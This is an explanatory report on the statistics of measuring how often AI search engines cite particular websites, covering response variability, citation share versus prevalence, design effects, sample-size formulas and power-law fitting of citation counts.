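# How many queries are needed to estimate a share from varying AI outputs

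## What is being estimated, and why one measurement is not enough

AI search engines such as ChatGPT with web search, Google Gemini and Perplexity answer questions in prose and cite web pages. Companies, publishers and researchers count these citations to learn how often an engine cites a particular website. They also count other things, such as how often answers mention a brand or a model refuses a request. The result is usually a percentage. Because the answers can change each time a question is asked, this percentage is an estimate, and its error depends largely on how many answers were counted.

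Ai2 Asta, a research assistant made by the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, writes short literature reviews with references. In *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026) asked it the same question about the state of webometrics (the quantitative study of the web) on 29 October and 2 November 2025, from the same machine and location. The first report cited 8 papers and the second cited 9, but only 4 papers appeared in both. The two reports cited 13 different papers in total, so someone who asked only once would have seen an incomplete list of the papers Asta cites on the subject.

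In this report, a *prompt* is the text of a question sent to an AI system. A *query* is one submission of that prompt, so sending a prompt eight times makes eight queries. Each query returns one *response*. A *source* is a web domain, such as nih.gov, that a response can cite.

### How much responses differ

Researchers usually measure the agreement between two responses with the Jaccard index. It is the number of sources that both responses cite, divided by the number that at least one of them cites:

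$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The index runs from 0 (no sources in common) to 1 (the same sources). Comparing papers instead of domains gives the two Asta reports an index of 4/13, or about 0.31. For two lists of equal length, an index of J means that a fraction 2J/(1+J) of each list also appears in the other, so an index of 0.31 means that a little under half of each list is shared, not 31%.

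Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, sent the same 200 queries on each of three consumer topics (bird feeders, multivitamins and running gear) to Gemini, Perplexity and SearchGPT, OpenAI's search product, every day for nine days. The nine responses to each prompt form 36 pairs, and the median overlap of cited domains between paired responses was about 0.3 on Gemini, 0.33 to 0.40 on SearchGPT and 0.50 on Perplexity. So roughly two thirds of the sources in a Perplexity response also appeared in another response to the same prompt, compared with a little under half on Gemini. Two responses cited exactly the same set of domains in 3 to 8% of pairs on SearchGPT and Perplexity, and almost never on Gemini. Longer answers were no less stable than short ones, and on Gemini the overlap stayed near 0.3 whether a response had ten citations or seventy.

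The web or the engine could also have changed over the nine days. A change over time in the distribution that responses come from is called *drift*. Asking more often on one day reduces the effect of chance variation but not of drift. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) separated the two. They followed 32 German-language prompts, eight in each of four Swiss markets, on ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Mode and Perplexity for about 45 days. From one day to the next, the cited sources overlapped by 0.34 to 0.42 on average, depending on the market. They then sent each prompt up to ten times to each engine and compared only responses less than 24 hours apart, whose cited sources overlapped by 0.32 to 0.43.

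If drift caused most of the variation, the same-day figure would be clearly higher, and it isn't. The comparison is a little uneven. The same-day figures leave out responses without citations, while the day-to-day rule scores a pair with one empty response as zero overlap. But that unevenness pushes the day-to-day figures down, and they still come out no lower. (Schulte and colleagues read an overlap of 0.35 as a turnover of 65% of sources per day. With lists of similar length, about half of one day's sources return the next.)

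Sielinski found further evidence for this by storing a fingerprint of the text of each cited page. Most pages were unchanged from day to day while their citation counts moved. Over longer spans, drift probably matters more. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, reports an audit in which the pages cited by Google's AI Overviews overlapped by only 18% across two months, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. Without a same-day figure for the same prompts, though, we can't tell how much of the change is drift and how much is chance.

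Sielinski works for IQRush, a company that sells measurements of this kind, and Schulte is affiliated with Aurora Intelligence, a firm whose data the day-to-day analysis uses. A company that sells repeated measurements benefits from the finding that one is not enough. Still, groups with no declared stake in that market find variation just as large. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, sent one cybersecurity prompt ten times to Google Deep Research, an agent that writes long reports from many searches. Each report cited a median of 79 distinct web addresses, and the median overlap between two reports was just over 0.01. This figure is an extreme rather than a typical value, because the study used only one prompt and matched exact addresses, a stricter test than matching domains.

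The ranking of engines by stability also differs between studies. *Ask Again* (2026) measured the overlap of source domains on the same three engines and found Perplexity by far the most stable, whereas Schulte and colleagues found it much less stable than Gemini.

| Overlap of source domains between repeats | ChatGPT or SearchGPT | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sielinski, median | 0.33–0.40 | 0.29–0.31 | 0.50 |
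| Schulte and colleagues, mean within 24 hours | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| *Ask Again*, mean | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The studies differ in their prompts, languages and dates. For Perplexity, *Ask Again* counts the sources shown, because that engine's output does not mark which ones it cited. Whatever the reason for the reversal, someone planning a new collection cannot assume that Perplexity is stable. They would need to check with a preliminary collection, a *pilot*, using the prompts and engine they plan to study.

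### Where the variation comes from

Part of the variation arises because a language model draws each word (more exactly, each word fragment) at random from candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely candidate. Setting it to zero does not remove all the variation because, as *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* points out, this does not hold constant the index that the engine searches or the results it retrieves.

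Most of the variation seems to come from the search. An engine normally searches with different wording from the user's. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the traffic behind ChatGPT's answers to 80 prompts, each sent 20 times. On the two model versions for which they had the full set, every search they could observe was worded differently from the prompt. A single prompt led to 96 distinct pages over its 20 runs on the older version and 132 on the newer one, and more than 40% of those pages appeared in only one run.

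Even the provider of the search results can change. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT citations change when hidden search pipelines switch* reports that Chris Green repeated 1,000 prompts up to ten times each, and ChatGPT switched search providers between repeats for 11.6% of them. When the provider changed, the overlap of domains fell from 0.265 to 0.155. The overlap was already low without a switch, so switching explains only a small part of the variation.

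Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, come closest to separating variation due to search from variation due to writing. They sent 10,000 prompts three times each to Reddit Answers, which composes its responses from posts on the discussion site Reddit. For prompts from larger communities, when two runs retrieved identical posts, the two texts were nearly identical in 89.6% of cases. When the posts differed, the texts were nearly identical in only one of 8,657 pairs. Nearly all the variation on this system therefore came from retrieval. The proportions may differ on systems that search the open web instead of one site, but *Ask Again* reports a consistent result. Perplexity used the same search terms throughout in 298 of 400 groups of repeats, compared with 2 of 400 for ChatGPT, and Perplexity's sources varied less.

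Someone measuring from outside therefore cannot switch the variation off with any available setting. They need to collect enough responses for it to average out, which requires defining the average precisely.

### Citation share and prevalence

Two quantities dominate the field. The *citation share* of a source is the number of citations to it divided by the number of all citations, with both numbers summed over all responses. Its *prevalence* is the fraction of responses in which it appears at least once. For a source d in a collection of N responses:

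$$\text{share}(d) = \frac{\text{citations to } d}{\text{all citations}} \qquad \text{prevalence}(d) = \frac{\text{responses that cite } d}{N}$$

Suppose four responses come back, and nih.gov is the source of interest.

| Response | All citations | Citations to nih.gov | Share within the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 20 | 4 | |

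The citation share is 4/20, or 20%, and the prevalence is 3/4, or 75%. The average of the last column is 27.5%, which differs from the citation share because it gives every response, rather than every citation, the same weight. In that average, the one citation in the short response 2 counts five times as much as the one in the long response 1.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The ratio of totals measures what fraction of all the links an engine gives out go to nih.gov, and the average measures what fraction those links make up in a typical response. In *Measuring GEO Visibility*, Martinez (2026) formally defines a global share as one expected value divided by another, which is not interchangeable with the mean of per-response ratios. (GEO, or generative engine optimization, is the practice of making websites more visible in AI answers.) Here "citation share"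 always means the ratio of totals.

Martinez also notes that the average needs a rule for responses without citations. If the example had a fifth response that cited nothing, the citation share would stay at 20%. The average would still be 27.5% if one skipped the empty response, but 22% if one counted it as zero. Prevalence would fall from 75% to 60%, unless one counted only responses with citations. In the same-day collection of Schulte and colleagues, 57.8% of ChatGPT's responses had no citations. The fraction of queries that return a usable response is the *yield*. When it is low, one has to send many more queries than the number of usable responses one wants.

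Sources can also rank differently by share than by prevalence. A source cited many times in a few responses can have a higher share but a lower prevalence than a source cited once in each of many responses.

Prevalence has much wider use because it can be measured for anything that appears in a response, such as a citation, a refusal or a wrong answer. In the three rounds of Goyal and colleagues, Reddit Answers refused 1.06%, 1.06% and 1.04% of the 10,000 prompts. SciTechDaily describes a study that asked ChatGPT to judge more than 700 hypotheses ten times each. The verdicts were consistent for about 73% of the hypotheses, and 80% of answers were correct in the study's 2025 round. A researcher who asks a model fifty times whether an event will happen and gets "yes" in thirty responses has measured a 60% prevalence of "yes".

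The share being estimated can also be the fraction of AI recommendation lists that include a given brand. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* reports on an experiment in which 600 volunteers ran 12 prompts nearly 3,000 times through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI. The same list almost never came back, but one can still estimate the fraction that include the brand, which is much more useful to know than the contents of any one list.

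### Standard error and the width of an interval

Say that 30 of 100 responses mention a brand. Another 100 might give 26, or 35. The *standard error* is the typical size of such deviations: the standard deviation that the estimate would have if one repeated the whole collection many times. For a prevalence p from n independent responses it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which for p = 0.30 and n = 100 comes to 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. A *95% confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 21% to 39%. The 95% describes the method: if one repeated the collection many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value.

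The *interval width* is the full distance from the lower end to the upper, 18 points in this case, and the *half-width* is 9 points. People quote precision both ways ("18 points wide", "plus or minus 9"), and mixing them up puts the required number of queries wrong by a factor of four. The factor comes from the square root:

$$\text{width} = 3.92\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses, so halving the width takes four times as many responses. In the example, the interval is 9 percentage points wide at 400 responses and 4.5 at 1,600. Sielinski (2026) points out in *From Stochastic to Stable* that doubling the number of responses narrows the interval by only about 29%.

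Measured errors follow the same square-root rule after accounting for how the researchers measured them. Schulte and colleagues estimated the standard error of a brand's prevalence for a single prompt and found 0.370 with one run, 0.151 with four and 0.081 with seven. The square-root rule gives 0.185 for four runs and 0.140 for seven. The published figures fall faster because the researchers drew each subset from the same ten runs they used as the true value, so a subset of seven contained most of the runs it was compared with. They describe their values as a lower bound. For seven new runs, 0.14 is the better estimate, which gives a half-width of about 27 percentage points rather than 16. Reducing the standard error to 0.10 takes about 14 runs.

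Citation share needs a correction before the formula applies, because citations from the same response are not independent. In Sielinski's data, a Gemini response held about 40 citations but only about 11 distinct domains. Forty citations from one response therefore carry less information than forty from forty responses. The *design effect* is the factor by which this clustering raises the variance.

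Sielinski avoids the problem by resampling whole responses. He draws 200 responses at random, with replacement, from the 200 collected and recomputes the share. He repeats this a thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This method is called the bootstrap. On SearchGPT, tomsguide.com had a share of about 9.5% for running gear, with an interval from 5.5% to 12.5%. The share of runnersworld.com was 6.0%, with an interval from 4.0% to 8.0%. Even after 200 queries, the 3.5-point lead could have been due to chance.

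Repeated measurements varied less than that bootstrap interval suggests. When Sielinski ran the running-gear queries 25 times at ten-minute intervals, tomsguide.com's share stayed between 9.4% and 12.5%. Those runs all used the same prompts, whereas the bootstrap interval also includes variation from the choice of prompts. Whether to count that variation as error depends on whether the prompts are a sample from a wider population or a *fixed panel*, a set that is itself the object of interest.

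Intervals of this kind don't allow for drift. On the first day of Sielinski's collection, nationalgeographic.com had a 3.2% share of Gemini's citations on bird feeders, with an interval from 2.4% to 4.2%. On the following days it had almost none, and its nine-day average was 0.5%. That average is about six standard errors from the first day's share, a gap that chance almost never produces, so a change in Gemini between the first day and the second is a likelier explanation than the one Sielinski mentions, that one interval in twenty misses by chance. A thousand more queries on the first day would have narrowed the interval around a share that was still far above the nine-day average.

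### A few sources take most of the citations

The formula contains p, so the error differs between sources, whose shares vary widely. Citation counts roughly follow a *power law*: a few sources get many citations, and most get very few. A plot of share against rank, with both axes logarithmic, is close to a straight line. Sielinski found this pattern on all three engines and all three topics. The line stayed in nearly the same place from day to day, even as individual domains moved up and down along it. The power law's exponent measures the line's steepness, which varies with the engine and the topic.

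Schulte and colleagues measured the concentration with the Gini coefficient, familiar from statistics on income. It is 0 when all sources receive equally many citations and approaches 1 when a single source receives them all. With n sources in ascending order of their citation counts y₁ to yₙ,

$$G = \frac{2\sum_{i} i\,y_i}{n\sum_{i} y_i} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

Five sources with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 citations have a Gini coefficient of 0.4, and one of them has half the citations. The mean across the four engines and four Swiss markets was 0.715, with values from 0.671 on Perplexity to 0.782 on Google AI Mode. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found 0.68 for ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity taken together. All these values indicate a very unequal distribution, but they are not strictly comparable, because a larger collection picks up more sources with a single citation, which tends to raise the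 coefficient.

The long tail is also where a single collection misses the most domains. For running gear on Gemini, 146 domains appeared in all nine of Sielinski's daily samples, and 713 appeared in exactly one. On average, one day's 200 queries would have found about 79 of those 713.

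## Calculating the number of queries from a target width

The formula for interval width gives the precision that a known number of responses provides. Someone planning a collection knows roughly how wide an interval they can accept and needs to find the number of responses that achieves it. For prevalence, this takes one line of algebra. Citation share takes more work because citations arrive in batches, and the way a source's citations are spread across those batches can change the required number of responses by a factor of nearly twenty.

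### Prevalence

Squaring both sides of the width formula and solving for n gives

$$n = \frac{3.92^2\,p(1-p)}{W^2} = \frac{15.37\,p(1-p)}{W^2}$$

where W is the full width of the 95% interval. For a prevalence of 30% and a width of 15 percentage points, n is 15.37 × 0.21 / 0.0225, or about 143 responses. Someone content with a 90% interval can replace 3.92 with 3.29, which lowers the number to 101.

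| Prevalence | 15 points wide | 10 points wide | 5 points wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | 138 | 553 |
| 20% | 109 | 246 | 983 |
| 30% | 143 | 323 | 1,291 |
| 50% | 171 | 384 | 1,537 |

The formula needs p, the share the collection is meant to estimate. A poor guess does little harm in the middle of the range. Kalton, Brick and Lê point out in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* that p(1−p) falls only from 0.25 at 50% to 0.16 at 20% or 80%. Anyone with no idea of the prevalence can use 50%, which gives the largest n for a given width, and will at worst collect more than they need. The required number drops quickly for small prevalences, but a symmetric interval then describes the uncertainty poorly, so rare sources need a different kind of interval.

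The formula also assumes that the responses are independent. Collecting one response to each of n randomly chosen prompts meets this assumption. Several responses to the same prompt usually aren't independent, because they resemble each other more than responses to different prompts do.

Measured widths agree with the formula reasonably well. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski uses a benchmark width of 15 points for prevalence and tracks the widest interval among the regularly cited sources as responses accumulate. That interval narrowed to 15 points after 140 to 150 responses on Gemini, 100 to 140 on Perplexity, and 60 to 80 on SearchGPT. For the prevalences he reports, about 15% to 45%, the formula gives 87 to 169 responses. The Gemini and Perplexity results fall within that range, and the SearchGPT result falls slightly below it.

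### Citation share

Each random draw produces a whole response rather than a single citation, so n has to count responses.

Let C be the number of citations in a response and X the number that go to the source of interest. The mean of C is m, and the true citation share s is the mean of X divided by the mean of C. From n responses one estimates it as the ratio of the two totals:

$$\hat{s} = \frac{\sum X_i}{\sum C_i}$$

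Subtracting s from both sides and putting everything over the same denominator gives the error of the estimate:

$$\hat{s} - s = \frac{\sum (X_i - sC_i)}{\sum C_i} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum \frac{X_i - sC_i}{m}$$

The quantity X − sC is a surplus. A response with C citations would contain sC citations to the source if it matched the overall share exactly, and the surplus is how far the response lies above or below that. Over all possible responses it averages zero. The approximation on the right replaces the total number of citations with its expected value, nm. The error is then an average of n independent terms, and each of them has the variance

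$$V = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X - sC)}{m^2}$$

The standard error of the share is √(V/n), the interval is 3.92 times as wide, and solving for n gives

$$n = \frac{15.37\,V}{W^2}$$

The prevalence formula is the special case where C is 1 for every response and X is 1 when the source appears and 0 when it doesn't, which makes V equal to p(1−p).

In the earlier example, the four responses contained 20 citations, of which 4 went to nih.gov. The share is therefore 0.20, and the mean is 5 citations per response.

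| Response | C | X | 0.2 × C | Surplus | Surplus squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| Total | 20 | 4 | 4.0 | 0 | 3.44 |

Dividing 3.44 by 3 (one less than the number of responses, as usual for a variance estimated from a sample) gives 1.147, and dividing that by 5² gives V = 0.0459. An interval 10 points wide would then require 15.37 × 0.0459 / 0.01, or about 70 responses. Four responses are far too few to estimate V, but the steps are the same with four hundred.

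Survey statisticians worked this out long ago for a problem with the same structure. To estimate income per person, they draw households, add up the income, add up the people and divide, and both totals depend on which households they happened to draw. Verma (1993), in *Sampling Errors in Household Surveys*, a manual for the United Nations, gives the variance of such a ratio r = y/x as

$$\operatorname{var}(r) = \frac{1}{x^2}\left[\operatorname{var}(y) + r^2\operatorname{var}(x) - 2r\operatorname{cov}(x,y)\right]$$

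and then simplifies the computation by working with y − rx for each unit drawn, which is the surplus under another name. The covariance term matters more than it may seem to. Verma reproduces an example from Leslie Kish, whose 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling* is the usual reference on the subject, in which the two totals are 149 and 255 and the ratio is 0.58. The variance of the numerator alone would give a standard error of 0.058. The full formula gives 0.024, because units with a large x also tend to have a large y, and much of the variation cancels. The same happens with citations when long responses cite a source more often than short ones.

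The approximation needs a fairly stable denominator. Verma cites Kish's rule that the denominator's relative error should ideally be below 0.1 and should never exceed 0.2. For citations, that relative error is the standard deviation of C divided by m√n. In Sielinski's daily samples, the standard deviation ranged from about a third to just over half of the mean. The ratio was highest for bird feeders on Gemini (22.7 against a mean of 42.6), where 29 responses are enough to bring the relative error below 0.1. Collections large enough to give a useful interval will nearly always meet Kish's rule.

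### The same share can need 96 responses or 1,825

Suppose an engine puts exactly 10 citations in every response, a source has a 5% share, and the interval should be 2 percentage points wide, from 4% to 6%. These facts alone don't determine n, the number of queries needed.

Suppose the source appears in half of the responses on average, and never more than once in a response. Then X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, sC is 0.5, and the surplus is always 0.5 or −0.5. The variance of the surplus is 0.25, so V is 0.0025 and n is 96.

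If the source instead appears in only one response in twenty, but receives all 10 citations when it does, its share is still 5%. The surplus is 9.5 in the responses that cite it and −0.5 in the others, so its variance is 4.75 and n is about 1,825.

Treating every citation as an independent draw gives a number between the two. The binomial formula gives 15.37 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 1,825 citations, which is 183 responses at 10 citations per response.

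| How the citations fall | Variance of the surplus | V | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One citation in every second response | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 96 |
| Each citation independent | 0.475 | 0.00475 | 183 |
| All ten in one response of twenty | 4.75 | 0.0475 | 1,825 |

If a source receives either all ten citations in a response or none, the first citation shows whether the source also receives the other nine. The ten citations then carry only as much information as one, so the collection needs 1,825 responses, the same as the number of citations it would need if citations were independent.

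### The design effect

The middle row is a convenient baseline, because it depends only on the share and the mean number of citations. If citations were independent, V would be s(1−s)/m. The design effect D is the actual V divided by that baseline, so

$$V = \frac{s(1-s)\,D}{m} \qquad\text{and}\qquad n = \frac{15.37\,s(1-s)}{W^2}\cdot\frac{D}{m}$$

In the three cases above, D is 0.53, 1 and 10. In the example with four responses, V is 0.0459 and the baseline is 0.16/5 = 0.032, so D is about 1.4.

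Kish coined the term, and Kalton and colleagues explain that it covers every departure from simple random sampling, not only clustering. Dividing the sample size by D gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would give the same precision. For one response, the same division gives m/D, the *effective citations per response*. The first factor in the second formula is the number of independent citations the target requires, and dividing it by m/D gives the number of responses needed.

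For clusters of b observations each, there is a well-known expression that Lynn and Gabler trace to Kish's 1965 book:

$$D = 1 + (b-1)\rho$$

Here ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, which measures how alike the observations within a cluster are. For citations, it measures how much more likely a citation is to go to the source when another citation in the same response does. If a source gets either all ten citations in a response or none, ρ is 1 and D is 10. If it gets one citation in every second response, ρ is slightly negative, about −0.05. Kalton and colleagues consider a negative value unlikely in household surveys, where neighbours tend to be alike. Negative values arise easily with citations if an engine cites each source at most once per response, because one citation to a source then rules out another. Design effects well above 1 therefore indicate that engines cite the same source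 several times within a response.

Responses also differ in length, which raises the design effect further. In survey terms, they are clusters of unequal sizes, which Cochran's *Sampling Techniques* covers in a separate chapter. Kalton and colleagues replace b with a weighted mean, Σb²/Σb, which gives large clusters more weight. Their example has five clusters of 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 households, with ρ = 0.05. The plain mean of 20 gives a design effect of 1.95, and the weighted mean of 26 gives 2.25. The adjustment can be considerable for AI engines: Gemini's responses on bird feeders had a plain mean of about 43 citations and a weighted mean of about 55. Someone who computes V directly from the surpluses doesn't need this correction, since V already includes the effect of unequal lengths.

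### What a response is worth on three engines

In *From Stochastic to Stable*, Sielinski measured design effects on Gemini, Perplexity and SearchGPT for ten topics, from smoke detectors to unusual travel destinations. He sent each engine 125 queries per topic. He estimated the variance of each source's share with the jackknife, which recomputes the share with one observation left out at a time, and divided that variance by the variance the share would have if citations were independent. He then averaged these ratios over all the sources whose intervals excluded zero.

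The first two columns below give his figures, and the last two are calculated from them. The last column assumes a source with a 10% share and a target width of 5 percentage points, which requires 553 independent citations.

| Engine | Citations per response | Design effect | Effective citations per response | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 19.9–50.1 | 2.9–5.3, median 3.9 | 6.8–12.2, median 8.4 | 45–81, typically 66 |
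| Perplexity | 14.5–42.2 | 3.7–7.8, median 4.3 | 2.9–6.8, median 4.3 | 81–191, typically 128 |
| SearchGPT | 4.2–6.3 | 1.3–4.0, median 2.1 | 1.4–3.6, median 2.7 | 153–388, typically 204 |

So a Gemini response typically contains nearly six times as many citations as a SearchGPT response but provides only about three times as much information. Using the same data, Sielinski divides the number of responses by D and concludes that a SearchGPT response contributes about half an effective response and a Gemini response about a quarter. These figures correctly describe how much each engine loses to clustering, but they are easy to misread as a comparison of how much information each response provides. That comparison must also account for the number of citations per response, which puts Gemini ahead.

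He also attributes SearchGPT's low design effect to low clustering, but Kish's expression suggests another explanation. If we use the median number of citations and the median design effect, and treat responses as equally long, ρ is roughly 0.09 on Gemini, 0.19 on Perplexity and 0.23 on SearchGPT. By this rough calculation, two citations from the same SearchGPT response are more alike than two from the same Gemini response. SearchGPT's design effect is low because its responses typically have only five or six citations.

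This also limits what longer responses can contribute. As b grows, b/D approaches 1/ρ, which is about 11 for Gemini. If Gemini doubled its citations per response and ρ stayed the same, b/D would rise by only about 13%.

The effective number of citations per response depends on the topic as well as the engine, and comparing topics by raw citation counts can be badly misleading. On Perplexity, responses about smoke detectors had 42.2 citations on average, compared with 16.9 for coffee mugs, but the design effects were 7.8 and 3.7, so the effective numbers were 5.4 and 4.6. SearchGPT cited slightly more sources per response for smoke detectors than for creamy milk candy (5.7 against 4.7), yet a response about candy had two and a half times as many effective citations.

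For prevalence, the order of the engines reverses, as it did for the measured widths above. SearchGPT needed the fewest responses and Gemini the most. Repeat citations don't count towards prevalence, so Gemini's long lists add no precision. They make a common source more likely to appear somewhere in the response, which moves its prevalence towards 50%, where the variance is largest. A collection designed for one measure can therefore be too small for the other on the same engine.

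Kalton and colleagues stress that a published design effect applies to one particular estimate, differs between estimates within the same survey, and should not automatically be used to plan another survey. Sielinski's figures are averages over sources, and individual sources can differ from them. For example, an engine may cite one shop five times in a response but cite a magazine with the same share only once. The figures are still good enough for judging whether a plan needs 60 responses or 600.

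Sielinski derives the same variance and square-root rule but gives no formula for n. His intervals come from a bootstrap that corrects for skewness, and their width has no closed formula. They differ most from the symmetric intervals for sources with few citations. The typical cases in the table would have more than a hundred citations to the source, so the symmetric interval is a reasonable basis for planning, though not necessarily for reporting the result.

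### A calculation for tomsguide.com

The share of tomsguide.com in SearchGPT's citations on running gear was about 9.5%, and a response on that topic had 6.6 citations on average. Sielinski uses 5 points as his benchmark width for citation share. He didn't publish a design effect for running gear, so the median for SearchGPT in his later study, 2.1, has to stand in for it:

$$n = \frac{15.37 \times 0.095 \times 0.905}{0.05^2}\cdot\frac{2.1}{6.6} \approx 528 \times 0.318 \approx 168$$

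Collecting 168 responses with citations should give an interval about 5 points wide if tomsguide.com is as clustered as the average source. It is probably more clustered than average, because the measured interval was 7 points wide even with slightly more responses.

The intermediate figure of 528 is the number of *independent citations* required, but people misread it in two ways. Some treat it as a number of ordinary citations and divide by 6.6, which gives 80 responses. This ignores the clustering, and the interval comes out 7.2 points wide instead of 5. Others take 528 as the number of queries, as one would for prevalence. This ignores that each response brings several citations, so they run three times as many queries as they need and get an interval 2.8 points wide, narrower than the target.

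| Reading of the 528 | Responses collected | Width obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary citations | 80 | 7.2 points |
| Independent citations | 168 | 5.0 points |
| Queries | 528 | 2.8 points |

The effect of each mistake depends on the engine. For the 10% share in the earlier table, Gemini requires 66 responses. A planner who treated citations as independent would collect about 17, and one who put queries into the binomial formula would collect 553. The first mistake is more dangerous. Collecting too many responses wastes money, but a planner who treats citations as independent will usually compute the final interval the same way. The report will then show an interval 5 points wide, as planned, and readers will be unable to tell that the real uncertainty is about twice as large.

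### From responses to queries

All these numbers count usable responses. With a yield of Y, obtaining n of them takes

$$\text{queries} = \frac{n}{Y}$$

rounded up. On identity protection, SearchGPT returned citations for 104 of 125 queries, a yield of 0.83. To get 100 usable responses at that yield, Sielinski calculates, one has to send 121 queries. For other topics SearchGPT's yield was as high as 0.99, while Gemini, which nearly always returned citations, produced only 113 usable responses out of 125 for homemade chili. At ChatGPT's yield of 0.42 in the same-day collection of Schulte and colleagues, 100 usable responses take 237 queries.

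These figures are averages, so 121 queries at a yield of 0.83 will return fewer than 100 usable responses nearly half the time. Someone who can't easily send more queries later should send 129, which gives about a 95% chance of at least 100 usable responses. Usually it is simpler to send 121, count the usable responses, and send any extra queries needed on the same day.

One can also accidentally correct for yield twice. If the mean number of citations, m, is calculated from all responses, including empty ones, it is already lower, so the formula gives the number of queries directly, and dividing by the yield would inflate that number. If prevalence is defined so that N includes responses without citations, those responses are usable, and only failed queries need replacing.

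In Sielinski's daily samples on running gear, SearchGPT returned citations for an average of 188 out of 200 queries, a yield of 0.94. Collecting the 168 responses needed for tomsguide.com therefore takes about 180 queries.

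## How a heavy-tailed distribution changes the answer

The calculation for tomsguide.com started from a known share of 9.5%. Before any responses are collected, the share has to be guessed, and a sensible guess depends on how unequally the engine spreads its citations over sources. People use "heavy-tailed" to describe both this distribution and the number of citations per response, which on Gemini averages about 43 and sometimes exceeds 200. The distribution across sources determines how large the shares are, while the distribution across responses affects how quickly an estimate settles. Confusing the two can lead to the false conclusion that no number of queries is enough.

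### Fitting a power law to citation counts

Let x be the number of citations a source received in a collection. Under a power law, the fraction of sources with count x is proportional to

$$x^{-\alpha} \quad\text{for } x \ge x_{\min}$$

The power law has a lower limit because real data rarely follow it down to the smallest counts. A smaller exponent α means more sources have very large counts.

In *From Stochastic to Stable*, Sielinski fitted this model to 29 of his 30 combinations of engine and topic. The other combination, smoke detectors on SearchGPT, had only 48 domains, too few for a stable fit. The exponents range from 1.56 to 2.42, with a median of 2.01, and seem to depend more on the topic than on the engine.

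| Exponent α | Gemini | Perplexity | SearchGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corneal tomography (eye imaging) | 1.82 | 1.56 | 1.84 |
| Homemade chili | 1.78 | 1.90 | 1.85 |
| Coffee mugs | 1.95 | 1.89 | 2.02 |
| Travel destinations | 2.08 | 2.01 | 2.42 |
| Creamy milk candy | 2.26 | 2.18 | 2.18 |

He used the method that Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, set out for this problem. For a given x_min, one chooses the α that makes the observed counts most probable. With k sources at or above the limit, a good approximation for whole-number counts is

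$$\hat\alpha \approx 1 + k\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{x_i}{x_{\min}-\tfrac12}\right]^{-1}$$

Suppose five sources have 6, 8, 11, 20 and 60 citations, and the lower limit x_min is 6. Dividing each count by x_min − 0.5, or 5.5, and adding the natural logarithms of the results gives 4.84, so α is 1 + 5/4.84, or 2.03. The standard error is roughly (α−1)/√k, where k is the number of sources, which is 0.46 with only five sources. To choose x_min, one repeats the fit for each candidate value and keeps the value that gives the smallest maximum vertical gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fit.

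Clauset and colleagues compared ways of estimating the exponent on 10,000 simulated counts with a true exponent of 2.5. The likelihood method for whole numbers was the most accurate, at 2.49. The version for continuous data gave 4.46 on the same counts, so it matters which formula a software package uses. Fitting a straight line to a log-log plot and reading off its slope gave 1.5 from a histogram and 2.57 from a rank plot. The stated error for the rank plot was 0.006, far too small to account for the bias. Corral, Serra and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2019), in *The distinct flavors of Zipf's law*, reached a similar conclusion from their own simulations, that one should fit the distribution of counts rather than the ranks.

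The likelihood method returns an exponent for any data. *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) points out that in the continuous case the formula depends on the data only through their geometric mean. A sample from a completely different distribution can therefore produce the same α. To check whether a power law fits, Clauset and colleagues simulate thousands of data sets from the fitted power law and refit each one. The p-value is the fraction of simulated data sets that lie further from their own fit than the real data do from theirs, and they reject the power law if it is 0.1 or less.

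Sielinski's data passed the test in 25 of 29 cases. The four failures, with p-values from 0.019 to 0.089, are weak evidence against a power law, because a threshold of 0.1 would reject about three of 29 exact power laws by chance. The 25 passes are also weak evidence for a power law, because Clauset and colleagues show that with about 100 observations the test usually can't distinguish one from an exponential distribution or a log-normal one (in which the logarithms of the counts follow a bell curve). Sielinski's collections contain between 50 and 544 domains, and the fits use only those above x_min. Clauset and colleagues recommend about 1,000 observations above x_min to estimate it reliably.

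Their procedure also has a third step, a direct comparison with rival distributions, which Sielinski does not report. When they applied the procedure to 24 well-known data sets, 17 passed the first test, but only one, the frequency of words in English text, had no plausible rival distribution. Visits to nearly 120,000 websites, probably the data set most similar to AI citations, failed the first test. A much larger collection of citations might fail as well.

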